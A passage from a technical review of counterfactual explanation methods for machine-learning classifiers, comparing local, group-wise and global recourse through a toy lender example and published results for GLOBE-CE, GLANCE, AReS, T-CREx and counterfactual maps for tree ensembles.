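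A single equation also doesn't make the explanations at different scales agree. A user obtains them from separate runs with different settings, and nothing in the objective links the runs. For the toy lender, the global action raises both of B's scores by 3, while B's local explanation leaves income unchanged. Each is correct at its own scale, but someone who receives both needs to know why they differ. In the documentation for the CEL software, Furman and colleagues also list local, global and group methods as three separate categories, with PPCEF under local.

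The equation also covers only the instances in X₀. An applicant who arrives after the search has no row in S and no magnitude in K, so someone would have to choose a base vector and a magnitude for them separately. *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* similarly criticises some existing group methods, which optimise counterfactuals for a fixed group and do not extend to new members.

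## What sharing an explanation costs

When people share an explanation, the total change they have to make can stay the same or rise, but it can't fall. The proof is short: as with the base vectors of the matrix formula, a search allowed more actions can still return any solution that uses fewer. If T(G) is the lowest total cost at which the model approves everyone with at most G actions, then

T(1) ≥ T(2) ≥ … ≥ T(N) = the sum of everyone's cheapest local changes

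The final equality holds because N actions are enough to give each of N people their own lowest-cost change, and no total can be lower than that. Similarly, if D(G) is the lowest total with at most G directions and a magnitude chosen separately for each person, then D(1) ≥ D(2) ≥ … ≥ D(N), and D(N) equals the same sum. D(G) is never higher than T(G), because a shared action is a shared direction with the same magnitude for everyone.

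For the toy lender that requires 10 on either score, the applicants pay the following amounts.

| What the applicants share | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action, (3, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| One direction, income | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
| Two actions, (3, 0) and (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Two directions, income and savings | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

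The single direction requires 5 points more than separate answers, all of them from B, who needs 8 instead of 3. The single action requires 10 points more, shared among everyone.

The inequality applies only to totals, so an extra action can still leave some people worse off. Suppose only income can change, and nine refused applicants need 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 more points. A single action for all nine has to be +4, for a total of 36. The best two actions are +2 and +4, with a total of 26, and the best three are +1, +3 and +4, with a total of 22. Adding the third action lowers the total by 4 points, but the two applicants who need 2 points now have to add 3.

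The proof also requires that everyone gets approved. If the toy lender's explanation is allowed to leave someone out, A and C can get approved by adding 3 to income alone, at a cost of 3 points each, half the cost of (3, 3). A low cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people the explanation helps.

### When sharing a direction costs nothing

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves anyone whose score is high enough. Its decision boundary is a straight line or, with more features, a flat surface. Suppose it approves x when w·x + b ≥ 0, with the list of weights w scaled to length 1. By Euclidean distance, the nearest approved point to a refused applicant is

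x′ = x − (w·x + b) w

*Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) derives this formula for the case b = 0. Only movement along w raises the score, so any sideways movement just adds distance. The number in brackets differs from person to person, but w is the same for everyone, so all the local explanations point in the same direction and sharing that direction adds no distance.

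The second toy lender is linear and approves applicants whose two scores total at least 12. A is 2 points short and needs +1 on both scores, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. B and C are each 3 points short and need +1.5 on both, a distance of 2.12. The three distances add up to 5.66 whether or not the applicants share a direction. If all three take the same fixed action, it has to be +1.5 on both scores, which raises the sum to 6.36 because A moves farther than necessary.

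Ley and colleagues extend the result to features that are unequally hard to change. If C is a diagonal matrix of feature costs and y₀ = w·x₀ + b is the applicant's current score, the cheapest change is

δ = −y₀ C⁻²w / ‖C⁻¹w‖²

Again, only y₀ depends on the person. If a point of savings is twice as hard to gain as a point of income, everyone at the second lender should add four points of income for each point of savings.

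A fixed action has no such advantage. Furman and colleagues note that a single vector depends on the farthest observation, and Ley and colleagues note that approving everyone this way makes the average cost equal to the farthest person's. This is exact for a linear classifier, but for other classifiers the true cost can be higher. At the original lender nobody needs more than 3 points, yet the shared action costs everyone 6 because it has to suit people who need to change different features.

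According to Ley and colleagues, one direction is guaranteed to be optimal only when the boundary is flat. The original lender's boundary has two straight edges and crossing either is enough, so two directions match the local total. Suppose the lender instead required 10 on both scores. A, B and C would then need changes of (2, 8), (8, 3) and (3, 8). These are three different directions, so even with two shared directions the total would exceed the local total.

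### GLOBE-CE: one direction and individual magnitudes

GLOBE-CE looks for a good shared direction by testing random ones. Ley and colleagues measured the size of a change in their experiments by counting one unit for each tenth of a numerical feature's range and one for each change of category. They generated random vectors of size 2 and kept the one that brought the most affected instances to the desired output. They then multiplied it by a range of values from 0 to 5 and recorded the smallest value that worked for each instance. The largest change was therefore 10 units, which they treated as the most a person could feasibly do. A variant called dGLOBE-CE uses several directions, adding at each step the one that works for the most people not yet covered.

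The search's result depends on the cost at which it compares vectors. At 3 points, (3, 0) gets A and C approved while (0, 3) gets only B approved, so the search correctly selects income. At 8 points, (8, 0) and (0, 8) both get everyone approved, so counting approvals can't separate the income and savings directions, even though their totals are 13 and 19.

Ley and colleagues also explained what magnitudes mean for categorical features, which the matrix formula doesn't do. They store a feature with four possible values as four numbers, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. They multiply a vector by the magnitude, add it to these numbers, and choose the value with the largest entry. With the vector (0, −1, 1, ½), any change leads to the third value, because its entry grows most. People with the second value switch when the magnitude exceeds ½, people with the first when it exceeds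 1, and people with the fourth when it exceeds 2. A larger magnitude therefore changes more people's categories, but doesn't move anyone further into a category. Ley and colleagues proved that every such vector amounts to a sequence of if-then rules. On the German Credit dataset, rules about account status alone covered 81.2% of the refused applicants at a cost of 1. Adding rules about telephone and employment raised this to 93.9%, at an average cost of 1.12.

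The main results, on four datasets and three types of model, fit the theory fairly well. With logistic regression, which is linear, going from one direction to three changed nothing on the two datasets with the most numerical features. On home-equity credit data (HELOC), for example, coverage stayed at 100% and the average cost at 0.5. With XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and has a jagged boundary, three directions raised HELOC coverage from 58% to 80% at the same average cost. But on German Credit with XGBoost, coverage fell from 95% to 83%. Adding directions can't reduce coverage in an exact search, so this drop must come from the random search.

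On HELOC with a neural network, GLOBE-CE covered 93% of people in under five seconds, while AReS, the rule-based method, covered 5.4% in almost three hours.

### The best shared action may be nobody's own

Kavouras and colleagues use two refused people, x₁ and x₂, to show that finding everyone's local answer and keeping the few that help the most people can fail. They plot the possible actions as points, with the cost of each action as its distance from the origin. For each person, a line separates the actions that work from those that don't, and the lowest-cost local action (a₁ for x₁, a₂ for x₂) is the point on that line nearest the origin. A shared action has to lie beyond both lines, and the lowest-cost one, a₃, is a compromise that neither person would have chosen alone. Action a₂ has a lower cost than a₃ but leaves x₁ refused.

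The example works only if the boundary bends. If the boundary were straight, the two lines would be parallel, and the smallest shared action would be the local action of the person farther from the boundary.

The shortcut fails on the original toy lender, which has a bend, when only one action is allowed. The local answers are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 0), and none of them approves all three applicants. The action that does, (3, 3), is not among them. The shortcut works when two actions are allowed, because (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both local answers and together give the best total of 9.

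*Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (2026) still uses the shortcut. It starts from one local counterfactual for each high-risk node in a network, then repeatedly adds the one that covers the most new nodes for its size, within a fixed budget. Even the best selection can't return a compromise that isn't in any node's own explanation.

### The problem of choosing a few actions

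Kavouras and colleagues call their version of the task s-GCE, for a global counterfactual explanation with at most s actions. For a set of actions C, it uses two measures:

- eff(C) is effectiveness, the share of affected people for whom at least one action in C works.
- avc(C) is the average cost, over the people C helps, of the cheapest action in C that works for them.

The task is to maximize eff(C) and minimize avc(C) with at most s actions in C. There is usually no single best answer. With one action for the toy lender, (2, 0) helps a third of the applicants at an average cost of 2, (3, 0) helps two thirds at 3, and (3, 3) helps everyone at 6. Of any two of these, one helps more applicants and the other has a lower average cost. But (0, 3) helps a third at a cost of 3, so (2, 0) *Pareto dominates* it, meaning that (2, 0) is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

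Kavouras and colleagues proved that s-GCE is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case exactly in time that grows only polynomially with its size. They showed that it contains Max s-Cover, a problem already known to be hard, which asks which s sets from a given collection together cover the most elements. Each element becomes a refused person, and each set becomes an action that works for exactly the people in that set. The s actions that together work for the most people are then the s sets that cover the most elements. The problem is hard even when cost plays no role and the list of actions is known.

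Earlier papers contain similar results. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) proves that choosing the best k explanations is NP-hard when people act on them strategically, and *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* gives a proof for graphs that is similar to the one by Kavouras and colleagues.

The proof matters less when only four actions are needed, because a computer can check all of the roughly 3.9 million sets of four in a list of 100 candidate actions. The larger practical difficulty, as Kavouras and colleagues also stress, is finding good candidates among an unlimited number of possible actions.

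Effectiveness is submodular, which means that an action adds no more to a set that already contains other actions than it would on its own or in a smaller part of that set. This makes approximate solutions easier. At the toy lender, (3, 0) gains two approvals on its own but only one if (2, 0) is already in the set, because (2, 0) already gets A approved. Fournier and Medya give a short proof for shared changes to graphs. If a new change helps someone whom nothing in a large set helped, then nothing in any smaller part of that set helped them either.

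For such measures, one can keep adding the action that helps the most new people. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) uses this greedy method as a benchmark for procedures that select arguments for deliberative polls, and gives its standard guarantee. The method achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. The guarantee applies only to the candidates on the list, so it doesn't help if the list lacks (3, 3).

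Average cost, by contrast, can rise or fall when an action is added. On its own, (2, 0) helps A at an average cost of 2. Adding (3, 0) also helps C, and the average rises to 2.5. If the first action is (3, 0) instead, it helps A and C at an average cost of 3. Adding (2, 0) then helps nobody new but gives A a lower-cost option, so the average falls to 2.5. A greedy search that tries to keep the average low may therefore reject an action because it helps people who are harder to help. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* avoids this conflict between coverage and average cost by maximising coverage alone, counting a graph as covered only if its counterfactual lies within a set distance, which someone still has to choose.

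### How GLANCE chooses them

GLANCE first sorts the affected people into many small clusters with similar features. For the average member of each cluster, it generates several different actions that lead to approval. In the experiments, Kavouras and colleagues used DiCE, an existing tool for generating varied local counterfactuals. GLANCE then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest sum of the distance between their average members and the distance between their average actions. The merged cluster keeps both sets of actions. When s clusters remain, GLANCE selects the action in each cluster that works for the most members.

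Clustering with both distances can group people with different features if similar actions would help them. Kanamori and colleagues argued that clustering leads to poor shared actions, but Kavouras and colleagues reply that this is true only when clustering uses features alone.

In the toy lender example, each applicant starts as a cluster with one action, their lowest-cost local one, and distances are in points. A and C are 1 apart in features and 1 apart in actions, for a total distance of 2, while B is 16 from each. With s = 2, GLANCE merges A and C, picks +3 income because it works for both, and leaves B with +3 savings. This is the best possible pair of actions. With s = 1, GLANCE can choose only from the three local actions, so it returns +3 income and B stays refused.

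GLANCE could find (3, 3) only if DiCE had also proposed it as one of several ways to get somebody approved. Like the shortcut its paper warns against, GLANCE selects from actions generated for single points, so it relies on those actions being varied enough to include a good compromise.

The results confirm that the choice of candidates affects cost. In the 2024 version of Kavouras and colleagues' paper, GLANCE's average cost on HELOC with logistic regression was 1.40 with candidates from random sampling, 1.55 with DiCE, and 21.52 with candidates copied from the nearest approved people. Effectiveness was almost 100% each time. Kavouras and colleagues nevertheless write that different ways of generating candidates consistently give near-optimal results.

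The same version includes a second algorithm, T-GLANCE, which splits people by their features in a decision tree and assigns one action to each branch. With XGBoost on Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, T-GLANCE helped 99.86% of people at an average cost of 1.80, while the clustering algorithm helped 99.85% at 5.98. Letting people choose among the tree's four actions could only have lowered the 1.80, so the clustering algorithm did not find a set of four actions with a much lower average cost.

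### GLANCE and GLOBE-CE compared

Kavouras and colleagues compared GLANCE with five other methods on five datasets and three types of model, allowing each method four actions. Kanamori and colleagues' tree method did not finish on the Adult dataset within 20 hours, which left 72 comparisons. GLANCE dominated the other method in 41 of them (57%), and dGLOBE-CE dominated GLANCE in one. In the remaining 30, one method was more effective and the other had a lower cost.

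GLANCE dominated Fast AReS, the faster version of AReS, in only one of 15 comparisons. Fast AReS had low costs because it helped few people, as few as 6% in one case, and people near the decision boundary need the smallest changes. Kavouras and colleagues regard any result below 80% effectiveness as impractical, which rules out all of Fast AReS's results and none of GLANCE's. They also report that GLANCE dominates every other method when they lower its effectiveness to match the other method's. The 2024 figures show exceptions. On HELOC with logistic regression, for example, GLOBE-CE still had a lower average cost than GLANCE, 0.60 against 0.70.

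GLOBE-CE and dGLOBE-CE account for 25 of the 41 wins, so the count depends heavily on how the researchers limited them to four actions. They allowed GLOBE-CE one direction with at most four magnitudes. The table compares the results under this limit with GLANCE's and with results for GLOBE-CE without a limit, taken from the 2024 version. Each entry gives effectiveness and average cost.

| Dataset and model | GLANCE, up to 4 actions | GLOBE-CE, up to 4 magnitudes | GLOBE-CE, no limit |
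|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, XGBoost | 99.5% at 2.96 | 87.2% at 4.73 | 92.3% at 1.22 (43 actions) |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 100% at 1.55 | 99.9% at 0.66 | 100% at 0.44 (513 actions) |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 98.9% at 19.99 | 28.3% at 32.73 | 30.3% at 2.11 (17 actions) |
| Adult, logistic regression | 100% at 1.04 | 99.9% at 2.34 | 100% at 1.20 (545 actions) |
| German Credit, neural network | 95.3% at 1.25 | 95.1% at 2.11 | 95.7% at 1.12 (4 actions) |

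HELOC has only numerical features, so with logistic regression it is close to the linear case above, and there a single direction required less change than GLANCE's four actions, even with the limit. With XGBoost on the same data, a single direction gave no recourse to about 70% of people, however many magnitudes they could use. GLANCE found recourse for nearly everyone, but the changes averaged 20 units, twice what Ley and colleagues considered feasible, so many of those people could not realistically make them.

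Kavouras and colleagues illustrate the effect of limiting the number of actions with COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, and an XGBoost model. By default, GLOBE-CE produced 67 separate actions, which helped most people at low cost. When they cut these to three, GLOBE-CE's effectiveness fell sharply and its average cost rose, whereas GLANCE did well on both measures with three actions.

Some of that decline probably comes from how they chose the magnitudes. With four magnitudes on COMPAS and XGBoost, GLOBE-CE had an average cost of 9.75 in the 2024 version and 4.73 in the final one, with the same effectiveness of 87%. On HELOC with XGBoost, dGLOBE-CE's average cost was exactly 128 in all five test splits, which suggests a preset grid of magnitudes. If moving farther never undoes an approval, a simple way to choose them well is to sort people by the magnitude they need and look for the best places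 to cut the list into four.

Furman and colleagues ran GLOBE-CE and GLANCE as baselines for their own method. On a simple dataset called Blobs, GLOBE-CE had a validity of 0.99 at an average distance of 0.25, and GLANCE had a validity of 1.00 at 0.42. On handwritten digits, GLANCE's validity was only 0.30 and GLOBE-CE's was zero.

### Actions or directions?

Kavouras and colleagues object to directions on three grounds. First, if each person moves a different distance along a direction, there can be as many separate actions as there are people. Second, keeping only a few points along the direction may give a poor set of actions. In their two-person example, the actions a₁ and a₂ help both people at lower cost than the two points on the best shared direction. Third, a direction has no endpoint.

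The first objection is more serious for some datasets than for others. With logistic regression, GLOBE-CE's output amounted to 545 actions on Adult but only one or two on German Credit, where most features are categorical. The number of actions may also overstate how hard they are to read. "Raise income, by between 1 and 4 points" covers four actions and is easier to understand than four unrelated ones. Ley and colleagues make this argument and show the magnitudes as a histogram or a curve of coverage against cost. However, participants in Kavouras and colleagues' user study preferred GLANCE's three actions to GLOBE-CE's full output.

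The missing endpoint is a bigger problem for a published summary than for an individual applicant, because GLOBE-CE computes a magnitude for everyone in the data and the lender can tell each applicant theirs.

Ley and colleagues argue for directions mainly because of their use in audits. An auditor checking whether a model requires more change from one group than from another needs the lowest cost for each. If an explanation overstates the cost for one group, the auditor may see a bias that doesn't exist or miss one that does. A fixed action overstates the cost for everyone who needs less than the farthest person, and it hides the differences between people. With (3, 3), A, B and C all appear to need 6 points.

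By the same standard, a single direction can also mislead. An auditor who looks only at the income direction would conclude that B needs 8 points, when 3 points of savings would be enough. Ley and colleagues allow for several directions, but an auditor has no simple way to know how many are enough. Comparing the results with local costs for a sample of people would be a sensible check.

Ley and colleagues tested the argument in a small user study, in which participants looked for a bias the researchers had built into a model. Four of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's explanations described the bias correctly, compared with none of the eight who saw AReS's. But the model was linear, the only case in which a single direction is sure to give each person their lowest-cost change.

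## Rules and maps that answer every case at once

The matrix formula only provides explanations for the people on a given list. Another way to join the three scales is to build one function that returns an explanation for any possible input. A person's local explanation is then the function's output for that person's features.

*Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2022) describes the usual counterfactual problem as a search for a function a with f(a(x)) = y′ for every input x that lacks the desired output y′. Chatzis and colleagues similarly write a summary for a population as a function h that assigns an action to each person. The scale then depends on how much h may vary. If h is constant, everyone gets the same action and the explanation is global. If h is piecewise constant, with one value in each of several regions,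 the explanation is group-wise. If h may take a different value at every point, the explanation is local.

The table shows one function of each kind for the toy lender that requires 10 on either score. It also shows the result of applying each function to D, the new applicant, who has 2 for income and 6 for savings.

| Form of h | Advice | Total points for A, B and C | Result for D |
|---|---|---|---|
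| Constant | +3 on both scores | 18 | Refused at (5, 9) |
| Piecewise constant | +3 income if savings are 5 or less, otherwise +3 savings | 9 | Refused at (2, 9) |
| Unrestricted | Raise the higher score to 10 | 8 | Approved after +4 savings |

The advice in the last row differs for nearly every applicant when it is stated as an amount to add, but it takes only two values when stated as a target. These are "reach income 10" for applicants whose income score is higher and "reach savings 10" for those whose savings score is higher. A piecewise constant function can therefore give everyone the smallest change they need, provided its values are regions to reach instead of amounts to add.

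### Early versions: rule sets and trees

AReS, the method of Rawal and Lakkaraju, comes close to being such a function. Each of its rules names a subgroup, a current state and a new state. A rule might read: among foreign workers, if income is below 8 and savings are below 5, change to an income of 10 or more and savings below 5. AReS searches for the set of rules with the best weighted score, which combines how often the advice is correct, how many people it covers, how easy the chosen features are to change and how large the changes are. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju allowed at most 20 rules, 10 subgroups and 7 conditions per rule.

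They also proved an early unification result. If AReS may use only one rule, and that rule's conditions specify every feature value of one person, its objective reduces to those of earlier local methods. The proof assumes that each feature has a finite number of values. As with the matrix formula, the local answer comes from changing the settings and rerunning the method, so it can't be looked up in an existing summary.

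In tests on three datasets, accuracy levelled off at about 10 to 15 rules. With a neural network, AReS found working recourse for 99% of the affected population on COMPAS and 78% on German Credit, but with a random forest on German Credit it found it for only 40%. Its average recourse cost was lower than that of every local method compared. Shared rules can't beat exact local answers on cost, so the local methods must have pursued other objectives or searched imperfectly. Each average also left out the people whose recourse failed.

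AReS is not a function, because a person can match several rules or none. Only 0.5% to 1.5% of people matched more than one rule, and AReS gives them the rule most likely to work. Matching no rule is a bigger problem. When Amoukou and Brunel tried AReS on new cases from three datasets, its rules covered only 43%, 44% and 81% of the cases.

AReS also has to sort numerical features into bins. Ley and colleagues found that too few bins led to unrealistic advice and too many made the search very slow. With n combinations of feature values, there can be almost n³ three-part rules, many of them redundant. On German Credit, one setting produced 119,708 candidates that together offered recourse to 84% of people. Evaluating all of them took 300 seconds, but the search reached 84% after five seconds.

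A decision tree sends every input to exactly one leaf, so it has no gaps or overlaps. Kanamori and colleagues used this property in counterfactual explanation trees, which assign one action to each leaf. The path to a leaf also shows why its members receive that action. To find a good tree, the method randomly changes the splits and looks for a low value of cost plus γ times the failures, where the user must choose the weight γ.

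SOGAR, a method by Chatzis and colleagues, replaces this random search with an exact one. Total cost and total failures are both sums over the leaves, so once a split is fixed, SOGAR can solve the two sides separately and add the results. It keeps every tree that no other tree dominates, which shows the user the whole trade-off between cost and failures without having to choose γ. The guarantee holds for a given maximum depth, set of possible splits and list of actions. On German Credit with LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees, Kanamori and colleagues' trees failed 31% of people at an average cost of 0.13, while SOGAR failed 3% at 0.11. The comparison favored SOGAR because Chatzis and colleagues reported only its tree with the lowest sum of cost and failures. On the Adult data, the older method did not finish within an hour, while SOGAR took about 20 minutes with the same type of model.

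Even an exact search still assigns fixed amounts, though, and these can fail new applicants like D.

### How T-CREx finds its rules

In *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues point people to regions instead. A counterfactual rule in their method, T-CREx, is a box in the input space, such as "income of 10 or more and age between 30 and 50". Two quantities describe a box R:

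feasibility(R) = P(x ∈ R)

accuracy(R) = P(f(x) = y′ | x ∈ R)

Feasibility is the share of realistic inputs that fall in the box, and accuracy is the share of those inputs that receive the desired output. A rule is valid if its feasibility is at least ρ and its accuracy at least τ. It is maximal if no larger valid rule contains it. The main experiments set ρ at 0.02 and τ at 0.9 or 0.99. For a person x, the best rule is the one that minimises

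cost(x, R) = number of features x must change to enter R − feasibility(R)

Feasibility is at most 1, so the number of changed features comes first and feasibility decides between rules that tie.

Suppose the toy lender has records of 100 applicants. Thirty have an income of 10 or more, 15 have a lower income but savings of 10 or more, and the lender refused the other 55. T-CREx would proceed as follows.

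1. It trains a decision tree, called a surrogate, to imitate the lender. The tree splits at income 10 and then, for lower incomes, at savings 10. Every node of the tree corresponds to a box, including the nodes that split further, so this tree supplies five candidate rules.
2. It keeps the maximal valid rules. These are "income of 10 or more", with a feasibility of 0.30, and "income below 10 and savings of 10 or more", with 0.15.
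3. It cuts the whole input space along every boundary of these rules. The cuts at income 10 and savings 10 produce four cells.
4. It picks any one point in each cell and finds the best rule for it. In the cell that contains all refused applicants, both rules require one changed feature. The income rule costs 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 and the savings rule 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, so the income rule wins.
5. It merges neighbouring cells that have the same best rule. A second decision tree does this by learning to predict the best rule for each cell's chosen point, using only the existing cuts. Each leaf of this tree is a metarule, a region of inputs for which one counterfactual rule is best.

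A local explanation then takes only a lookup: the second tree sends the person to a metarule, which names the rule to follow.

One point can represent its whole cell because all points in a cell lie on the same side of every boundary. They all need changes to the same features to satisfy a given rule, and the rule's feasibility doesn't depend on the starting point. Each rule therefore has the same cost throughout the cell, so the same rule is best for every point in it.

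The explanation in this example is global because all refused applicants share one cell. The T-CREx rule for A, B and C is to reach an income of 10. For B, this means adding 8 points of income, when adding 3 points of savings would have been enough. The cost function counts B's income change as one changed feature, whatever its size.

Bewley and colleagues deliberately left out distance. They argue that because distance varies continuously, no box of noticeable size would be guaranteed to have a single best rule. This is slightly too strong, because everyone in the sizeable box with income between 6 and 9 and savings between 1 and 5 is closer to the income threshold. But the whole group for whom income is the shorter route forms a triangle, with the diagonal of the square as one side. Boxes can only approximate this triangle, and they would have to become ever smaller towards the diagonal.

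### What the rules look like and how well they work

For the Adult census data, T-CREx summarised the ways to get a "high income" prediction in two rules and five metarules. In one of the paper's examples, an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree works 35 hours a week. The rule for this person is to be married and have at least a bachelor's degree, while staying between 40 and 51 years old and working no more than 40 hours. At 55, the same person would fall under another metarule and also have to work at least 41 hours. The age and hours conditions are part of the advice, because the rule gives no assurance of a "high income" prediction when they aren't met.

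The same rule can require different changes from different people. In the diabetes data, twelve test patients received a rule requiring a glucose level of at most 139.5 and an age of at most 30.5. The five who were young enough had to lower their glucose by 7.5 to 41.5. Six of the other seven already had low enough glucose and only needed to be younger, which is impossible. Bewley and colleagues acknowledge that T-CREx cannot yet exclude such advice, but they expect it could without major changes.

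They compared T-CREx with AReS and with LORE and RF-OCSE, which find rules for single cases, on nine datasets with XGBoost models. The version with τ = 0.99 had the most accurate rules on eight datasets, and the version with τ = 0.9 had the most feasible rules on all nine. T-CREx often gave the same rule to tens or hundreds of test cases. It was also far faster, as each version needed less than five seconds for all test cases in all nine datasets, while AReS averaged about 13 times that long for each case in the HELOC data. Although T-CREx ignores distance, both versions required smaller changes than AReS and LORE on seven datasets, perhaps because large boxes tend to be close to more people.

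The accuracy figures describe the cases already inside a box, so they can mislead a person who makes the smallest possible change and stops at the edge. Suppose the surrogate placed the lender's income threshold at 9.5 instead of 10, and few people in the records had incomes between the two. The rule "income of 9.5 or more" would be highly accurate, but the lender would refuse A, B and C if they stopped at 9.5. This may help explain why T-CREx's advice often failed in later tests by Chatzis and colleagues.

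The method's other weak point is the size of its grid. With m rules and D features, the grid can have as many as (2m + 1)ᴰ cells, because each rule can add two cuts to each feature. Four rules could produce 81 cells with two features (the paper prints 27 for this case) and about 3.5 billion with ten. Real grids are much smaller, since rules share boundaries and a feature that no rule uses adds no cuts. The paper's example with four rules and two features produced only 15 cells, which merged into seven metarules. This helps explain how T-CREx could handle the 23 features of HELOC. Still, Bewley and colleagues stopped any run that exceeded 100,000 cells. Runs reached this limit more often when the surrogate was a forest of several trees, and a single tree often gave rules that were at least as good.

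### From one person to a region

Amoukou and Brunel's rules, which came before T-CREx, move between scales by widening a condition. Their method first looks for the smallest set of features S that could plausibly change the decision. To do this, it keeps a person's other features fixed and estimates the probability of the desired output among similar cases:

P(f(X) = y′ | the features outside S equal the person's values) ≥ π

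It then searches for ranges of the features in S that make the desired output very likely, giving priority to ranges that contain many real cases. The result is a local counterfactual rule. In a regional rule, the other features can vary within given intervals instead of having to match one person's values. If the intervals shrink to a point, the regional rule becomes a local one.

In a loan example, the local rule for a 20-year-old who earns 35,000 and works 25 hours a week is to move to 35–50 hours and a salary of 40,000–50,000. For a 25-year-old who earns 45,000 for the same hours, it is 40–45 hours and 48,000–50,000. A regional rule covering both could be 35–45 hours and 40,000–50,000. The 25-year-old could meet the regional rule by working ten more hours for the same salary, but would still fall outside the ranges in their local rule. A regional rule has a high probability of success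 across the region as a whole, so it can fail for some of the region's members.

To test the rules, Amoukou and Brunel used them to generate specific changes and counted how often these reversed the decision. On a breast cancer dataset, local rules always succeeded, whether the change was to the positive or the negative class. Regional rules succeeded in 89% and 90% of cases, Kanamori and colleagues' trees in 100% in one direction but 21% in the other, and AReS in 63% and 34%. But on COMPAS, AReS did slightly better than the regional rules, with 98% and 100% against 90% and 98%.

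Ranges also allow for people who can't follow advice exactly. When Amoukou and Brunel added small random errors to the changes generated from local rules, the outcome stayed the same in at least 96% of cases on the two datasets they tested.

### Exact maps for tree ensembles

Boxes can't follow the diagonal in the toy lender's square, but a computer can find the nearer threshold for any applicant without describing the two groups as boxes. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, use this idea to find exact local explanations for tree ensembles such as random forests. Each tree in an ensemble splits features at thresholds, so the ensemble as a whole divides the input space into boxes within which the prediction never changes. A counterfactual map assigns every input to the nearest box that has the desired prediction:

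map(x) = the box H, among those with prediction y′, that minimises d(x, H)

The counterfactual is the point of H closest to x. It has the same value as x for each feature already within the box's range for that feature, and every other feature is moved to the nearer end of its range.

The map divides the input space into regions by nearest box, forming a generalised Voronoi partition. An ordinary Voronoi partition uses points instead of boxes, as when a city is divided into districts by nearest post office. At the toy lender, one approved box contains incomes of 10 or more, and the other contains lower incomes with savings of 10 or more. The boundary between the two regions is the diagonal of the refused square. The map assigns A and C to the income box and B and D to the savings box, so all four get their lowest-cost change.

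With more features and boxes, the districts become complicated, and under Euclidean distance their borders can curve. Khouna and colleagues therefore store the boxes in an index called a k-d tree instead of drawing the districts. The tree groups nearby boxes into containers, and those containers into larger ones. A search opens the nearest container first and keeps track of the closest approved box found so far. It stops once every unopened container is farther away than that box, so its answer is provably optimal. On a breast cancer dataset, the index had about 2.5 million nodes, and an average search visited around 2,700 of them.

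The main experiments used forests of 100 trees, each five levels deep. Khouna and colleagues compared their method with OCEAN, an exact method that solves a new optimisation problem for every case. Times are in seconds.

| Dataset | Preparing the map | 1,000 answers from the map | 1,000 answers from OCEAN | Nodes in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 557 | 45.2 | 1,143 | 2.5 million |
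| COMPAS | 0.2 | 1.4 | 619 | 280 |
| FICO credit | 0.9 | 17.6 | 1,273 | 4,790 |
| Pima diabetes | 467 | 32.1 | 42,983 | 4.5 million |
| Seeds | 120 | 8.5 | 5,069 | 1.6 million |

Counting OCEAN's preparation time of a few seconds, the map saves time overall after about 505 cases on the breast cancer data and after only 11 on the diabetes data. Exact answers matter to an auditor because the approximate methods in the comparison can miss the nearest counterfactual or find none. LIRE, which considers only regions that contain training data, always found a counterfactual, but on average its counterfactuals were up to 3.4 times as far away as necessary. Feature Tweaking, which works on one tree at a time, found no valid counterfactual in 41% to 93% of cases.

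Larger forests mainly make the map slower to prepare. With 1,000 trees of depth 10 on the breast cancer data, preparation took almost two hours, but an answer still took only about 34 milliseconds. A faster version stops after extracting one million boxes and assumes that any of the unexplored space might have the desired prediction. An answer is certain to be optimal if the nearest known box is at least as close as the nearest unexplored space. This version took three minutes to prepare, and every answer was still provably optimal in all the configurations tested.

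Khouna and colleagues call the map a form of global explanation. It does cover every input, but no auditor can read millions of boxes.

The map's groups are also somewhat arbitrary. To save time, Khouna and colleagues use an extraction method that doesn't guarantee the smallest number of boxes. If it cut the toy lender's income box in two at savings 5, applicants on opposite sides of the cut would belong to different groups even though they would get the same advice. The individual answers are exact, but an auditor shouldn't draw conclusions from which applicants share a box.

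### Regions compared with shift vectors

Unlike separate runs of the matrix formula, T-CREx can't give local and group-wise answers that contradict each other, because the local answer is the rule given in the person's metarule. This agreement means that B's answer includes five more points of income than necessary. A counterfactual map avoids this excess but provides no short summary for the individual answers to agree with.

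A shared region doesn't show how much each person has to change, so an auditor comparing two groups has to calculate the distance for each member. This is easy with a map and possible with any rule.

A popular region can also produce an implausible result. In the example, the income rule has a feasibility of 0.30, but it moves A to (10, 2), which is implausible if almost all approved applicants have savings of 4 or more. The density term in the matrix formula would penalise that point. Khouna and colleagues note that one could remove implausible boxes before building the index.

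The two approaches suit different models. The second toy lender, which requires a total of 12, has a sloping boundary. One shared direction gives all its applicants the smallest possible Euclidean change, but a surrogate tree can only approximate the slope with a staircase of boxes, and a finer staircase needs more rules. Tree ensembles have boundaries made of flat steps, which boxes describe exactly and gradient searches can't follow. Khouna and colleagues' method needs access to the trees. T-CREx needs only the model's outputs, so it works with either kind of model, but its surrogate limits its accuracy.

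## Matching groups to counterfactuals by assignment and transport

Rules and maps divide up the input space. Another approach matches a list of refused applicants to a list of approved profiles they could move to, with the least total change. Each applicant's explanation is the profile they are matched with, and whether it is local, group or global depends on how many applicants share that profile.

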